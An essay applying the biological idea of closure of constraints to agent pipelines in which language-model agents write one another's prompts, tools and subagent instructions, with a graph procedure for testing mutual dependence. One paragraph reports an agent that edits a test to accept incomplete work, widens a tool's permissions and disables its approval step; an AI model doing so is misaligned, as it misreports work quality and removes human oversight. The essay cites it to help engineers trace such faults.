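# When AI agents write one another's prompts, tools and subagents: closure of constraints or a chain from the designer?

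## What closure of constraints is, and why it is asked of AI agents

In some AI systems, agents built on language models write the instructions and code that steer other agents. For example, a planning agent assigned to repair a large piece of software might write a prompt, a page of standing instructions, for a worker agent. The worker follows that prompt and writes a tool, a short script that runs the software's tests and sorts the failures. The planner then uses the tool, and the results affect what it does next. The three seem to form a circle in which each shapes the next, but they may equally form a chain that starts with the person who wrote the planner's own prompt.

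In theoretical biology, *closure of constraints* is the condition in which the parts that govern a system's activity also produce and maintain one another, as the enzymes and membranes of a living cell do. Biologists and philosophers of biology use the concept to distinguish a self-maintaining whole from a collection of parts that merely work side by side. They developed it for cells and organisms, so applying it to software takes some care with the terms used in both fields.

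### Agents and the text around them

A language model by itself turns text into more text. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026), it becomes an agent only when other software supplies at least a memory that lasts from one call to the next and tools to act with. That software, the *harness*, runs a loop. It passes the prompt to the model, carries out the action that the model's output specifies, adds the result to the text the model sees, and calls the model again. An *agent* is a program that calls a language model repeatedly, uses tools and acts on the results to complete a task. A *pipeline* is a set of agents, with their prompts and tools, through which work passes.

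A *tool* is code that an agent can call, such as a search function or a test runner. A *prompt* is the standing text that sets an agent's role, task and rules. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a harness that assembles the prompt at the start of a run from separate blocks, including one for the agent's identity, one for memories from earlier sessions and one for advice on each tool. Unlike a prompt, a message passes from one agent to another once and has no further role.

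The same harness has commands for starting, listing and stopping *subagents*, which are agents that another agent starts. According to *RocketSmith* (2026), a paper on designing rockets with agent systems, a subagent has its own prompt, tools and context window (the text the model can see at one time), and returns only a summary of its final answer to the parent. Starting a subagent is simple. In the system described in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026), the parent opens a terminal, launches a new copy of itself and gives the copy a packet describing the task.

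The model is usually *frozen*, meaning that its weights, the numbers set by training, do not change while the pipeline runs. The text and code around it, called the harness, do change, and this can affect performance a great deal. Gertler and colleagues cite a comparison in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% on fifty programming tasks in one harness and 12% in another. That is one success against six, too few to give a reliable ratio. But they also cite GPT-4 going from 2.7% to 28.3% on a different benchmark when a more elaborate harness replaced an early one. They note that leading coding agents now write portions of their own harness.

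### Processes and constraints

The usual definitions come from *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (Montévil and Mossio, 2015), which starts by distinguishing two causal roles. A *process* is a change that transforms something or uses it up, such as a chemical reaction or the passage of oxygen from the lungs to the tissues. A *constraint* alters how a process goes while staying unchanged over the time the process takes. The simplest case is an inclined plane, which steers a ball rolling down it. The rolling neither makes nor maintains the plane.

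Formally, let A → B be a process in which A becomes B. Then C is a constraint on that process, at a time scale τ, if and only if two conditions hold:

1. At τ, the process under the influence of C differs, in its outcome B, from the process without C.
2. The aspects of C that make this difference stay the same, at τ, while the process runs.

An enzyme meets both conditions. It makes a reaction that might otherwise take centuries run fast enough to be useful to the cell, and when the reaction is over, the enzyme has the same configuration as at the start. During the reaction it binds to the molecules it works on and may gain or lose electrons, and over much longer periods it decays, so it meets the second condition only at the time scale of the reaction. The vascular system also meets both. It carries oxygen close to every cell instead of leaving it to spread by diffusion, and the layout of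 the vessels doesn't change while the oxygen travels from the lungs, though the body may grow new vessels over months.

Since both conditions have to hold at the same τ, a thing is a constraint only relative to a particular process and duration. An inert molecule in the same flask is present during the process but is not a constraint on it, because it does not change what happens to A.

A constraint also gives no energy or matter to the process it steers. Montévil and Mossio argue that this holds even for the heart, which seems to give kinetic energy to the blood. The muscle cells burn chemical energy, which belongs to the process. The heart's architecture (the shape of the organ, the fibres in its cells, the paths along which electrical signals travel) stays the same from one beat to the next and channels that energy. The word "heart" covers both the architecture and the process. "Agent"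 may need a similar distinction, since it covers both a prompt that stays fixed during a task and a conversation that grows as the task goes on.

### Dependence between constraints

Constraints wear out. Enzymes break down and vessels need repair. When the replacement or repair of one constraint relies on the action of another, the first *depends* on the second. In the formal version, C1 is a constraint at time scale τ1, and C2, at its own time scale τ2, constrains a process that produces the very aspects of C1 that matter for C1's role. C1 is then the dependent constraint and C2 the generative one. (El-Hani, Coutinho and Leite (2025), in *Closure of Constraints and the Individuation of Causal Systems in Biology*, write "enabling" for "generative" and mean the same.)

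A ribosome, part of the cell's protein-building machinery, makes an enzyme by joining amino acids in the order specified by a strand of messenger RNA, a working copy of a gene. Building the enzyme uses up neither the ribosome nor the strand, so both act as constraints on its production. The enzyme will in turn act as a constraint on the reaction it catalyzes, so it is a constraint that depends on two others.

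One process can need the output of another without their constraints depending on each other in this sense. Suppose that C2 constrains a process that turns A2 into A1, and that C1 constrains the next process, which turns A1 into B1. The second process needs the first, but neither constraint depends on the other, because C2 had no part in making C1. Similarly, each station on an ordinary assembly line needs the piece from the station before it, but no station builds the next. In the opening example, the planner uses the worker's script, but the planner's prompt would depend on the script only if the script acted on a process that produces or repairs the prompt.

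Dependence can be *direct* or indirect. C1 depends directly on C2 if C2 constrains a process that contributes to at least one relevant aspect of C1, and no other process contributes to that aspect afterward. After the ribosome has strung the amino acids together, the chain still has to mature into a working shape. In cells with a nucleus, other proteins help it do so in a membrane network called the endoplasmic reticulum. The enzyme therefore depends directly on those proteins for its shape, and only indirectly on the messenger RNA. But it depends directly on the messenger RNA for its numbers, because the messenger RNA helps to determine how many copies the cell makes.

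Montévil and Mossio concede that they have no theoretical justification for giving directness so much weight. They presume that something as tightly integrated as an organism needs each part to be closely controlled by another part. Requiring directness excludes looser partnerships. In a band where some people hunt and others cook, each group needs the other, but hunting presumably contributes to anyone's upkeep only through later steps, so they would not count the band as a single closed system. They call for a finer description of such cases, which is needed because the result depends on how finely the observer divides the steps. They allow several constraints on one chain of processes to count as a single constraint, so if an observer groups hunting and cooking as "provisioning", the indirect dependence becomes direct.

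### Closure and the five-constraint diagram

A set of constraints is closed when it meets three conditions:

1. Each member depends directly on at least one other member.
2. For each member, at least one other member depends on it, whether directly or not.
3. The set does not split into two sets that are each closed.

The first two conditions give what Montévil and Mossio call overall closure. Adding the third gives strict closure, which is what they mean by "closure" unless they say otherwise. The third condition prevents two unrelated systems, such as two unrelated cells, from counting as one.

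They illustrate the definition with an abstract diagram of five constraints. Three of them form a ring: C4 acts on the process that produces C3, C3 on the process that produces C2, and C2 on the process that produces C4. The other two are outside the ring, one on each side.

| Constraint | Depends on another | Another depends on it | Place in the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | yes | no | outside, a product of the ring |
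| C2, C3, C4 | yes | yes | the closed set |
| C5 | no | yes | outside, acting on the ring |

C5 is an *external constraint* because it helps to produce something in the ring, but nothing in the diagram produces it. C1 depends on the ring for its existence and constrains a process, but that process produces no other constraint in the diagram. El-Hani and colleagues add that C1 and C5 are where this system connects with others, and that C1 may well be generative for a constraint elsewhere.

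An agent pipeline plausibly has something in both positions. The planner's first prompt, which a person wrote, is an obvious candidate for C5. A tool that an agent writes, and that then plays no part in writing any prompt or other tool, is in C1's position.

In the diagram, each member of the ring depends on only one other member. In organisms, a great many constraints depend on the cell membrane, on ribosomes or on the blood vessels, so closed loops overlap and sit inside one another. Montévil and Mossio therefore ascribe closure only to the largest set of mutually dependent constraints in the available description. The heart and the lungs need each other, for example, but only the whole set of organs is closed. They also derive that some members of a closed set must act on slower timescales than those on which the system renews them, and others on faster ones.

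### Circles that fall short, and systems that stay open

Many cycles whose parts depend on one another are still not closed in this sense, and the standard example is the water cycle. Clouds give rain, rain feeds springs, springs feed rivers, rivers fill lakes, and lakes give off the vapour that forms clouds, so each item contributes in the end to itself. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, explain that the cycle does not qualify because each item *becomes* the next one. Rain turns into the river rather than steering its formation while remaining rain. All of these items are therefore processes, not constraints. The sun and the shape and slope of the ground steer them, and the water cycle makes none of these.

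Mossio and Bich grant that rivers carve their beds, but reply that the water cycle would run even if the river left its bed unchanged. The carving modifies a constraint whose existence does not depend on the cycle. That seems right under the definition, but it does not settle the wider argument about which circular systems have goals. Georg Toepfer, whom they cite, counts the water cycle as a goal-directed system, along with organisms.

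A candle flame is a harder case. It keeps itself hot enough to burn, vaporises the wax that feeds it and draws in fresh air by convection, and the literature divides on whether it thereby constrains itself. Mossio and Bich point out that even if it does, it would generate only one large-scale constraint, not several that maintain one another. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) similarly holds that candles, tornadoes and the water cycle realise a closure of processes, but not necessarily one of constraints. It prefers the broader notion, closure of processes, because a constraint is itself a process when observed for long enough. Montévil and Mossio could accept that observation, since their definition already makes constraints relative to a time scale, but anyone applying the definition must then specify the time scale first.

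Agents can easily form a circle of the weaker sort. Two agents that pass a draft back and forth, each revising the other's text, are like the river and the cloud if neither agent writes the prompts that steer the revisions.

A closed system still exchanges energy and matter with its surroundings. A cell takes in food and gives off heat and waste, and if it stopped it would fall apart, because it would have nothing to channel and nothing to make repairs with. The closed ring exists only among the constraints, so the system always depends on its surroundings, including external constraints like C5. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) likewise defines autonomy as the internal regeneration of a system's constitutive constraints under material openness. By this reasoning, a pipeline that takes in electricity, tasks and data from outside could still be closed.

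### From Kant to the work-constraint cycle

The idea is much older than the definition. Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Judgement* (1790) that organisms are natural purposes, in which each part is both cause and effect of the others, whereas an artefact gets its purpose from a maker or user. In 1967 the psychologist Jean Piaget gave the idea its modern form by combining organisational closure with a constant flow of matter and energy through the organism. A few years later the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, and Varela (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, presented it with a computer simulation of a minimal case. Montévil and Mossio object that autopoiesis leaves open which constituents close the circle and at what level of description, so it cannot distinguish an organism from any other causal loop. The theoretical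 biologist Robert Rosen was more specific and placed closure among efficient causes, roughly the things that bring about a change without entering into it. In 2000 Stuart Kauffman tied the idea to physics with the work-constraint cycle. Energy does work only if something channels its release, as a cylinder and piston channel an expanding gas. An engine's cylinder is made by a builder, while a cell uses part of the work to rebuild its own channels. Mossio (2013), in *Closure, causal*, quotes Kauffman's slogan, "Work begets constraints beget work." Montévil and Mossio read Rosen's efficient causes as constraints and extended Kauffman's cycle to a network of constraints that maintain one another.

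### A mark of a whole, and the case of agents

To measure a system, explain it or intervene in it, one must first say what belongs to it. El-Hani and colleagues recommend closure for this purpose because it draws the boundary by function rather than by a physical barrier such as a skin or a wall. The members of the closed set make up the system, and everything else belongs to the environment, including things that act on the system all the time. A closed system also differs from an aggregate in what happens to the parts when the whole is gone. The pieces of a broken rock are still pieces of rock, and the components of a dismantled computer are undamaged. The parts of an organism do not last in this way, since each relied on others for its upkeep. Montévil and Mossio give both the rock and the computer as examples, and the computer example gives little reason to expect closure in software.

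Closure was at first meant to be a yes-or-no criterion. Close partnerships between organisms made that awkward, because two cells that depend directly on each other form one larger closed set, and the individual cells no longer seem to be distinct. One can still find them by counting dependencies. Let K(V) be the number of dependencies among constraints in the closed set that take place inside a volume of space V, and let V grow. K(V) rises quickly while V spreads through the first cell, levels off at its edge and rises again when V reaches the second. The drop in the rate of increase marks a boundary within the larger set, which makes closure partly a matter of degree. However, prompts and scripts have no obvious location in space, so applying this count to pipelines would require some substitute for volume.

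The criterion's proponents acknowledge that it has limits. Montévil and Mossio hold that an organism must be closed but that a closed system need not be an organism, and they leave open whether closure is necessary and sufficient for life. Mossio and Bich thought closure highly unlikely outside biology because, in their view, only very complex chemistry could sustain it. They were considering flames and chemical networks, and did not discuss programs that write one another's instructions.

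Such programs now exist, and researchers have begun to describe them in these terms. López-Díaz and Gershenson extend their closure-based account of agency from cells to artificial systems. *Dalek* (Xie, 2026) presents an agent system as a closed machine that maintains and reproduces itself, and points out that most systems fall short of this. Their agents can write new code and call it at once, but whether that code survives a restart or passes to a copy of the agent still depends on a file system, a deployment script or a human operator. Closure also bears on *individuality*, which means being an entity distinct from one's environment. This is the first of three conditions for minimal agency that *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) takes from earlier philosophical work. A dozen agents that write one another's prompts might be one such entity or twelve, and closure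 offers a way to decide without relying on the names engineers gave them.

Whether a system is closed matters to Mossio and Bich because they hold that a closed system has goals and functions of its own, while an artefact has only those that a designer or user gives it. Even someone who doubts this has a practical reason to ask. Gertler and colleagues describe an agent that first edits a test so that it accepts incomplete work, then gives a new tool permission to write files, and finally disables the approval step that governed the tool. No single change necessarily reveals the whole loss of control. If the altered parts form a chain from the designer's prompt, an engineer can correct the first link and have the rest rewritten. If they depend on one another, the parts that remain may write the fault back in.

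## How to test a pipeline for mutual dependence

An engineer who wants to know whether a pipeline is a chain or a loop can draw its parts as a graph, with an arrow wherever one part helps to write another. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the components of the pipeline.
2. Keep the components that steer a run and come out of it unchanged.
3. Draw an arrow from each component to every component that it helps to write.
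4. Delete every component that has no incoming arrow or no outgoing arrow among those left, and repeat until there is nothing more to delete.

Whatever remains after the deletion is the largest candidate for closure. The deletion is mechanical, but drawing the arrows takes most of the work because each arrow is a claim about what the written component would have been like without its writer.

### Listing the components

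Researchers who build self-improving harnesses have already made such lists. *HarnessCompass* (2026) divides a harness into seven types of component: the system prompt, tool code, tool descriptions, subagent configurations, memory, middleware (code that controls how the parts interact) and skills (files of reusable instructions for a kind of task). *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) lists only the prompt, memory, tools and hooks, which add guidance when the work reaches a certain state. Either list also needs the model itself and anything the designer wrote.

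The second step applies the two conditions for a constraint, with one task run as the time scale. A prompt or a tool normally passes, because the run doesn't change it. A message that an agent reads once does not pass, and neither does the conversation, which grows with every action. Whether memory passes depends on whether it changes during the run. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, the whole harness, including memory, changes only between rounds of tasks, so the memory passes. A notes file that agents rewrite throughout a run would not.

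A component also has to affect the run, which a skill file can't do if no agent opens it. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* that agents running on a weaker model, Qwen3-32B, loaded skill files only 25% of the time, compared with about 96% for strong models.

Even a text that the model does read may change little. Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, had an agent write four skills and tested them on 56 data-science tasks with nine model configurations. The models passed 68.3% of the tasks with no skill, 67.5% with a skill, and 66.9% with an irrelevant text about office supplies in the same format and of almost exactly the same length. But a constraint only has to change the outcome, not improve it, and an average can hide changes in both directions. With one shortened version of the skills, 20 of the 504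 pairings of task and model went from fail to pass and 19 went from pass to fail, though some of those changes are probably due to chance.

Other agent-written skills clearly do steer runs. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that generated skills often outperform handcrafted ones, so each component needs its own check. *Harness^2* (2026) tested components by removing one group at a time from a finished harness that scored 80.8 and rerunning the tasks without letting the system write a substitute. The score fell by 5.3 points without the skills, 3.7 without the scripts and 1.5 without the prompt-related parts. These drops are good evidence that the parts steer the runs, but they are no evidence about who wrote what, because the experiment did not repeat the writing.

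### What counts as evidence for an arrow

The easiest evidence to collect is the version history of the files. *HarnessCompass* makes that history clearer by starting with only a short prompt and a single shell command as the tool, without skills, middleware or subagents. The improvement loop must then have introduced every later component. But this history only links each component to the loop as a whole, and to draw the graph we need to know whether a particular prompt or tool contributed to it.

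Montévil and Mossio add to their definition of dependence that the relevant aspects of the dependent constraint "would not appear without this process", meaning the process that the generative constraint acts on. A pipeline meets this condition very easily, because the process that writes a tool is a series of model calls, and without them there would be no tool. Any text that slightly affected those calls would then count as a writer of the tool. A stricter test applies the counterfactual to the writer instead of the process. For example, one could remove the planner's prompt and check whether the pipeline still produces a tool with the features that matter.

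*Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* uses a similar test for arrows between processes. An arrow from p to q requires that q would not occur without p, and that the two interact for some period. The removal of p is hypothetical in the paper, but with software one can often carry it out by copying the pipeline, restoring an earlier state and running it again without p.

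Suppose a planner revises its own prompt after each batch of tasks, and the new version contains a rule to deal with date errors first. To find out whether a test script contributed to the rule, the tester restores the pipeline to its state just before the revision, disables the script and lets the planner revise the prompt again. If the rule still appears, the script did not contribute to it, even though the planner called the script and read its output the first time.

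One rerun is not enough, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, therefore repeats each intervention many times and reports its effect with a confidence interval. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, add a placebo. They restore a failed run to the state before a chosen step, insert a corrected action and let the agent continue five times. Then they do the same with the agent's original action and subtract its success rate, so that the correction gets no credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway. The same subtraction works for authorship:

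effect of X on Y = (share of rewrites with X in which Y has the feature) − (share of rewrites without X in which Y has it)

If the date rule appears in 17 of 20 revisions with the script and in 2 of 20 without it, the effect is 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75, and the arrow from script to prompt stays in the graph. If the counts are 17 and 16, the effect is 0.05 and the arrow comes out. For effects between these, the tester has to choose whether to draw an arrow. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) points out that one process may be a precondition for another or may only change its rate, and an effect of 0.2 looks like a change of rate. Anyone who wants a graph with definite arrows should set the threshold before seeing the results.

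Comparing the written texts is also better than comparing scores on later tasks. Shah found that redrawing an early step of a run also redraws every step after it, so an irrelevant step can seem to have an effect.

Removing a prompt can be a misleading test, because a planner without its prompt may do nothing and so produce no tool. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about orchestrators, the agents that assign work to others. Deleting one can stop the whole system, which confuses its contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running. The tester can avoid this by replacing the prompt's content with neutral text of the same length, much as Huang did with the office supplies.

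The two tests can give quite different results. Lu and colleagues compared them on a planning benchmark, using teams with an orchestrator. Importance was concentrated in a few agents when measured by removing agents, but spread almost evenly when measured by swapping the agents' models (0.58 against 0.93, where 1 is perfectly even).

Lin and colleagues give an example in which a skill is both removed and replaced. Without a skill, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 left out a necessary filter in one task and scored 0.67. It scored 1.0 with a skill that Opus 4.6 had written from earlier runs, and also with one written by a far smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. The two skills prescribed the same sequence of steps. Across three benchmarks, the average gains from skills written by seven models differed by at most 3.1 points.

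So the skill needed a writer, but not that particular one. I would still keep the arrow from the model to the skill, just as an enzyme depends on ribosomes even though another ribosome could have made it. The researchers kept the writer's prompt template fixed, so their experiment tests that arrow but doesn't show how much the template contributed.

Redundant writers cause the opposite error. If either of two prompts would have been enough to produce a rule, removing one at a time leaves the rule in place, and the tester draws neither arrow. On a benchmark of office tasks where two agents had the same role, Lu and colleagues found that removing one agent at a time gave most of the team an importance near zero. The tester can avoid this error by removing components that may be redundant together as well as separately, or by computing a Shapley value, which averages a component's contribution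 over all combinations of the others.

Asking a language model to predict the effect of a removal takes much less compute than a rerun, but the predictions are unreliable. When Lu and colleagues compared them with real removals on the planning benchmark, the two disagreed in 30 to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the real run failed.

Closure requires direct dependence, so if an editor agent rewrites a tool that a worker drafted, the worker's prompt keeps an arrow in the graph only for features that the editor did not change. Montévil and Mossio, however, accept indirect dependence for outgoing arrows. Requiring direct arrows in both directions, as *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* does, keeps the graph simpler but can exclude a component that contributes only through later steps.

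The other decision is whether each version of a file counts as a separate component. If it does, the graph can never contain a loop, since version 3 of a prompt cannot help write version 2 of a tool that already exists. Each component therefore has to be a lasting slot, such as "the planner's prompt", whose content may change. Montévil and Mossio do the same for organisms when they treat the network of dependencies as one block extended over time. An arrow from a slot to itself doesn't count, because the definition requires dependence on another member.

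### The deletion algorithm

The rule for deleting components follows from the first two conditions for closure. A component with no incoming arrow depends on nothing in the graph, and one with no outgoing arrow generates nothing in it. Deleting a component also removes its arrows, which may leave other components with no incoming arrows or no outgoing ones.

Chemists use a similar procedure to find autocatalytic sets, which are networks of reactions that make their own catalysts from a supply of simple "food" molecules. *A Concise and Formal Definition of RAF Sets and the RAF Algorithm* (Hordijk, 2023) gives an example with six reactions, one of which has no catalyst. Removing it deprives a second reaction of its only catalyst, so the second is removed too, leaving four. The algorithm removes a reaction only if it is missing an input, so it can keep one whose products the others don't use.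 Closure also requires each member to produce something that another member uses.

The order of deletion does not affect the result. If every member of a set has an incoming and an outgoing arrow within the set, no member can be deleted first, because each has both arrows while the others remain. The survivors therefore include every such set and form the single largest one. *Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Degeneracy and k-Core* (2026) gives a closely related argument for networks without arrows, that if two groups each meet a minimum number of connections per member, so does their union. *Hardness of Dynamic Core and Truss Decompositions* (2025) describes the (k, l)-core, the largest part of a graph in which every point has at least k incoming and l outgoing arrows. The deletion procedure computes the (1, 1)-core in time proportional to the number of arrows.

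If the graph has no loops, the algorithm deletes every component. To see why, suppose we start at any component and follow the arrows backward, moving each time to one of the current component's writers. We never return to a component we have already visited, and there are finitely many components, so we must eventually reach one that no other component wrote. This will typically be something the designer supplied. The algorithm deletes it, and the remaining graph still has no loops, so the same argument applies until nothing is left.

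Conversely, a loop of two or more components always survives. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* proves that every component of a closed graph lies either on a loop or on a path from one loop to another.

### An example with six components

An example pipeline has a designer's brief D, a frozen model M, a planner's prompt P, a tool T, a worker's prompt W and a report template R. The planner follows P and writes both the tool and the worker's prompt. The worker follows W and writes the template. The model does all the writing, so it has an arrow to every component except the brief.

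- **Version A** has the arrows D→P, P→T, P→W and W→R, along with M→P, M→T, M→W and M→R.
- **Version B** adds T→P: the tool's results now shape the planner's revisions of its own prompt.
- **Version C** adds W→T as well: the worker, following its prompt, now rewrites parts of the tool.

| Version | First round deletes | Second round deletes | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | D, M, R, T | P, W | none |
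| B | D, M, R | W | P, T |
| C | D, M, R | nothing | P, T, W |

In all three versions, the first round removes D and M because nothing in the graph writes them, and R because it writes nothing. In version A, the first round also removes the tool, which writes nothing either. Only P→W is left, and the next round removes both because P no longer has a writer and W has nothing left to write. In version B, P and T stay because each writes the other, but the worker's prompt is still removed because it wrote only the template. In version C, the worker's prompt stays because it helps to write the tool.

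Without the arrow T→P, version C has no loop and all six components drop out. The evidence for that arrow therefore deserves the most scrutiny, and a planner merely reading the tool's output while working on a task is not evidence for it. Because the result depends on a single arrow, a yes or no is too little to report. López-Díaz and Gershenson recommend reporting a profile of the evidence covering causal relevance, internal regeneration, controlled dependence on the outside and robustness. They treat closure as a hypothesis about a declared target and hold that no single experiment can establish it.

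The list of components can also make a loop appear where there is none. Suppose someone stores version A's planner prompt and report template in one configuration file and lists the file as a single component. The file then writes W, W writes the file, and both survive. Yet the part of the file that W writes has no influence on the part that writes W. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* describes a chemical network in which a loop appears only when two of the reactions are counted as one, and presents this as a useful way to compare perspectives. But such a loop misleads an engineer looking for the origin of a fault. Each component should be small enough that the part other components write is also the part that writes other components.

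Version C is strictly closed under one published definition but not another. Its three survivors meet Montévil and Mossio's definition, since three components cannot split into two closed sets of at least two each. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* calls a graph strictly closed only if no smaller part of it is closed, and proves that such a graph is always a single loop. Version C would fail this definition, since P and T already form a loop inside it. The looser definition suits the purpose better because organisms contain many overlapping loops, and the stricter one would exclude them too.

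### Two loops joined one way

The third condition, that the set must not split into two closed sets, has a gap. The argument for this is a new, unpublished derivation, although the theorem about loops and paths allows a graph of this shape.

Take a planner's prompt P and a tool T that help to write each other, and a worker's prompt W and a script S that also help to write each other. Between them is one more prompt, B, for an agent that briefs the worker. The tool helps to write B, and B helps to write W:

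P ⇄ T → B → W ⇄ S

Every component has a writer in the set and writes something in the set, so the first two conditions hold. The third holds because B would have nothing to write if grouped with P and T, and no writer if grouped with W and S. No division of the five gives two closed sets, so they meet the literal definition of one closed whole. But B, W and S don't write P or T, which would work exactly as before if someone deleted the other three.

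If B were removed and an arrow ran directly from T to W, the set would split into two pairs and fail the third condition. Oddly, then, adding B as an intermediary turns two wholes into one.

The condition's wording can also exclude too much. If we leave B out and join the pairs in both directions, with T→W and S→P, every component contributes to every other, at least indirectly, but the set still splits into two closed pairs. Montévil and Mossio can hardly mean to exclude this set, since they treat two cells that depend directly on each other as one larger closed system. They also treat two closed systems without mutual dependence as clearly separate, so the problem seems to lie in the wording and not in the idea behind it.

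A better test is whether every member can be reached from every other by following the arrows. The five components fail because no path leads from W back to P. The two pairs joined in both directions pass, and so do the survivors in versions B and C. Two unrelated cells also fail, so this test can replace the third condition, which was meant to exclude them. In a set of two or more, passing the test also guarantees that each member has an incoming and an outgoing arrow.

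Rosen set a precedent for this test. As Mossio reports, he called a system closed to efficient causation if one closed path contains all the arrows that stand for efficient causes. No closed path can contain T→B, so the five components would fail Rosen's test too. His criterion is stricter because it covers every such arrow in the system's diagram, so even one arrow from an outside component, such as the designer's brief, would break it.

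*Reformalizing the notion of autonomy as closure through category theory* (2023) describes another strict requirement, from Ezequiel Di Paolo and Evan Thompson, that the whole system cannot exist if any one of its enabling relations fails. This would exclude the five components, but arguably also version C, because its P and T could continue without the worker's contribution.

In practice this adds a step after the deletion, sorting the survivors into groups whose members can all reach one another. Standard graph algorithms do this about as fast as the deletion. The step matters because the survivors may form more than one group. *The Structure of Autocatalytic Sets* (2012) describes a chemical example where the largest autocatalytic set consists of two independent ones that share food molecules but no reactions.

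Sorting the five components gives the pair P and T, the pair W and S, and B by itself. An engineer who finds a fault in W or S can leave P and T alone, because nothing flows back to them. A fault in P or T can spread to all five components, so repairs have to start with that pair.

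## When one agent writes the instructions for its subagents

The simplest way for one agent to write another's instructions is to start a subagent. The details differ between systems, but the routine usually has six steps:

1. The parent agent picks out a subtask.
2. It writes instructions for that subtask.
3. It chooses which tools the subagent may call and what background information it will see.
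4. The harness starts the subagent with an empty conversation.
5. The subagent does the work and returns a report.
6. The harness discards the subagent, and the parent either finishes or starts another.

The instructions affect what the subagent does and stay the same while it works, so they are a constraint on that work. Since the parent wrote them while following its own prompt, the dependence graph has an arrow from the parent's prompt to the instructions. A loop would also need a path from the instructions back to the parent's prompt.

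### How AOrchestra builds a subagent

Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, describe a system whose central agent, the orchestrator, never works on the task directly. It has only two actions, which are to delegate a subtask and to finish with an answer. To delegate, it fills in four fields:

- **Instruction:** what the subagent must achieve, and what counts as success.
- **Context:** the findings from earlier attempts that the subagent needs.
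- **Tools:** the tools that the subagent may call.
- **Model:** the language model that the subagent runs on.

The subagent gets up to 50 steps and never sees the orchestrator's conversation. When it stops, another model summarises what it did, and the harness adds the summary to a history that the orchestrator reads before its next decision. The orchestrator can make up to ten attempts.

The orchestrator controls less than the four fields suggest, because the researchers wrote templates for both the orchestrator and the subagent. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and file reading, the orchestrator's template includes all four fields. The templates for the other two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (bugs in real software projects), omit the tools field. The orchestrator's text is then inserted into a second template to form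 the subagent's prompt. The orchestrator writes the subtask and the background, while the researchers wrote the step budget, the working rules and the output format. The SWE-Bench version also gives the subagent the role of an autonomous software engineer and requires exactly one command per reply.

One GAIA question asks how many of the twelve zodiac figures in a 2015 exhibition at the Metropolitan Museum of Art have a visible hand. In its first instruction, the orchestrator suggested some catalogue numbers, but they belonged to unrelated works, so in its second it told the new subagent not to use them. The fifth subagent found that the snake's hands were hidden in its sleeves before it ran out of time, and the orchestrator passed this on to the sixth. The orchestrator gave the correct answer, 11, on the tenth attempt, at a total cost of about $3.

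The table shows how often AOrchestra solved a task on a single try, compared with the best of the other systems that Ruan and colleagues ran on the same model, Gemini-3-Flash.

| Benchmark | Tasks | AOrchestra | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 165 | 80.0% | 66.1% (OpenHands) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 70 | 52.9% | 34.3% (Mini-SWE) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 100 | 82.0% | 64.0% (ReAct) |

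AOrchestra's large lead did not hold for every model. When the subagents ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, AOrchestra solved 76% of the SWE-Bench tasks, while Mini-SWE solved 84% with that model. AOrchestra also cost an average of $0.79 per GAIA question, against $0.07 for ReAct, a simple single-agent loop, on the same model. Some of the gain may come from extra computation rather than better instructions.

Two smaller experiments give better evidence about the arrows. On 50 GAIA questions, Ruan and colleagues changed only the context field. The subagents' success rate was 96% with context the orchestrator selected, 86% with no context and 84% with the orchestrator's entire context. The first two rates differ by only five questions, but the difference suggests that the selected context affects the subagents' work.

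In the other experiment, they ran the orchestrator on a much weaker model, Qwen3-8B, and left the subagents on Gemini-3-Flash. The score on GAIA fell from 80.0% to 57.0%. Changing the model that does the writing mattered far more here than it did for the skills that Lin and colleagues tested. But an orchestrator also decides how to split the task and when to stop, so worse instructions may explain only part of the fall.

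### How much of the text the parent writes

The parent has the most freedom in *Cutscene Agent* (2026), a system from Kuaishou's GameMind Lab that makes animated scenes for video games. A director agent usually delegates to preset specialists. The cinematographer, for example, has a prompt the designers wrote, four camera tools and a limit of 25 turns. But the director can also request a custom subagent. It then writes free-form instructions, which become the subagent's whole system prompt (the standing text at the start of its context). It also sets the turn limit and lists the permitted tools. The server that provides the tools enforces this list, so the subagent can't call any others, even if the director instructs it to.

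For example, the director could create a reviewer that can read the scene and take screenshots but not change anything. Custom subagents let the director combine existing tools under new instructions, but not add new tools. The paper describes this as the system extending its own capabilities, which is true only in a limited sense.

In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026), the parent writes less of the instructions. The system answers questions about very long documents by giving each subagent a different entry or group of entries. The parent picks one of three fixed system prompts (general, read-only or command-running) and writes only the task. For large jobs, it writes a short script that starts many subagents at once, inserting a different entry into the same wording each time. One document in the benchmark has 1,772 entries, so the same wording could go to 1,772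 subagents.

The system scored 81.4% on 199 questions, against 71.8% for an earlier coding agent on the same model, GPT-5. This comparison is between two whole harnesses, and Lumer and colleagues did not test the parts separately, so it doesn't show how much the parent's wording contributed.

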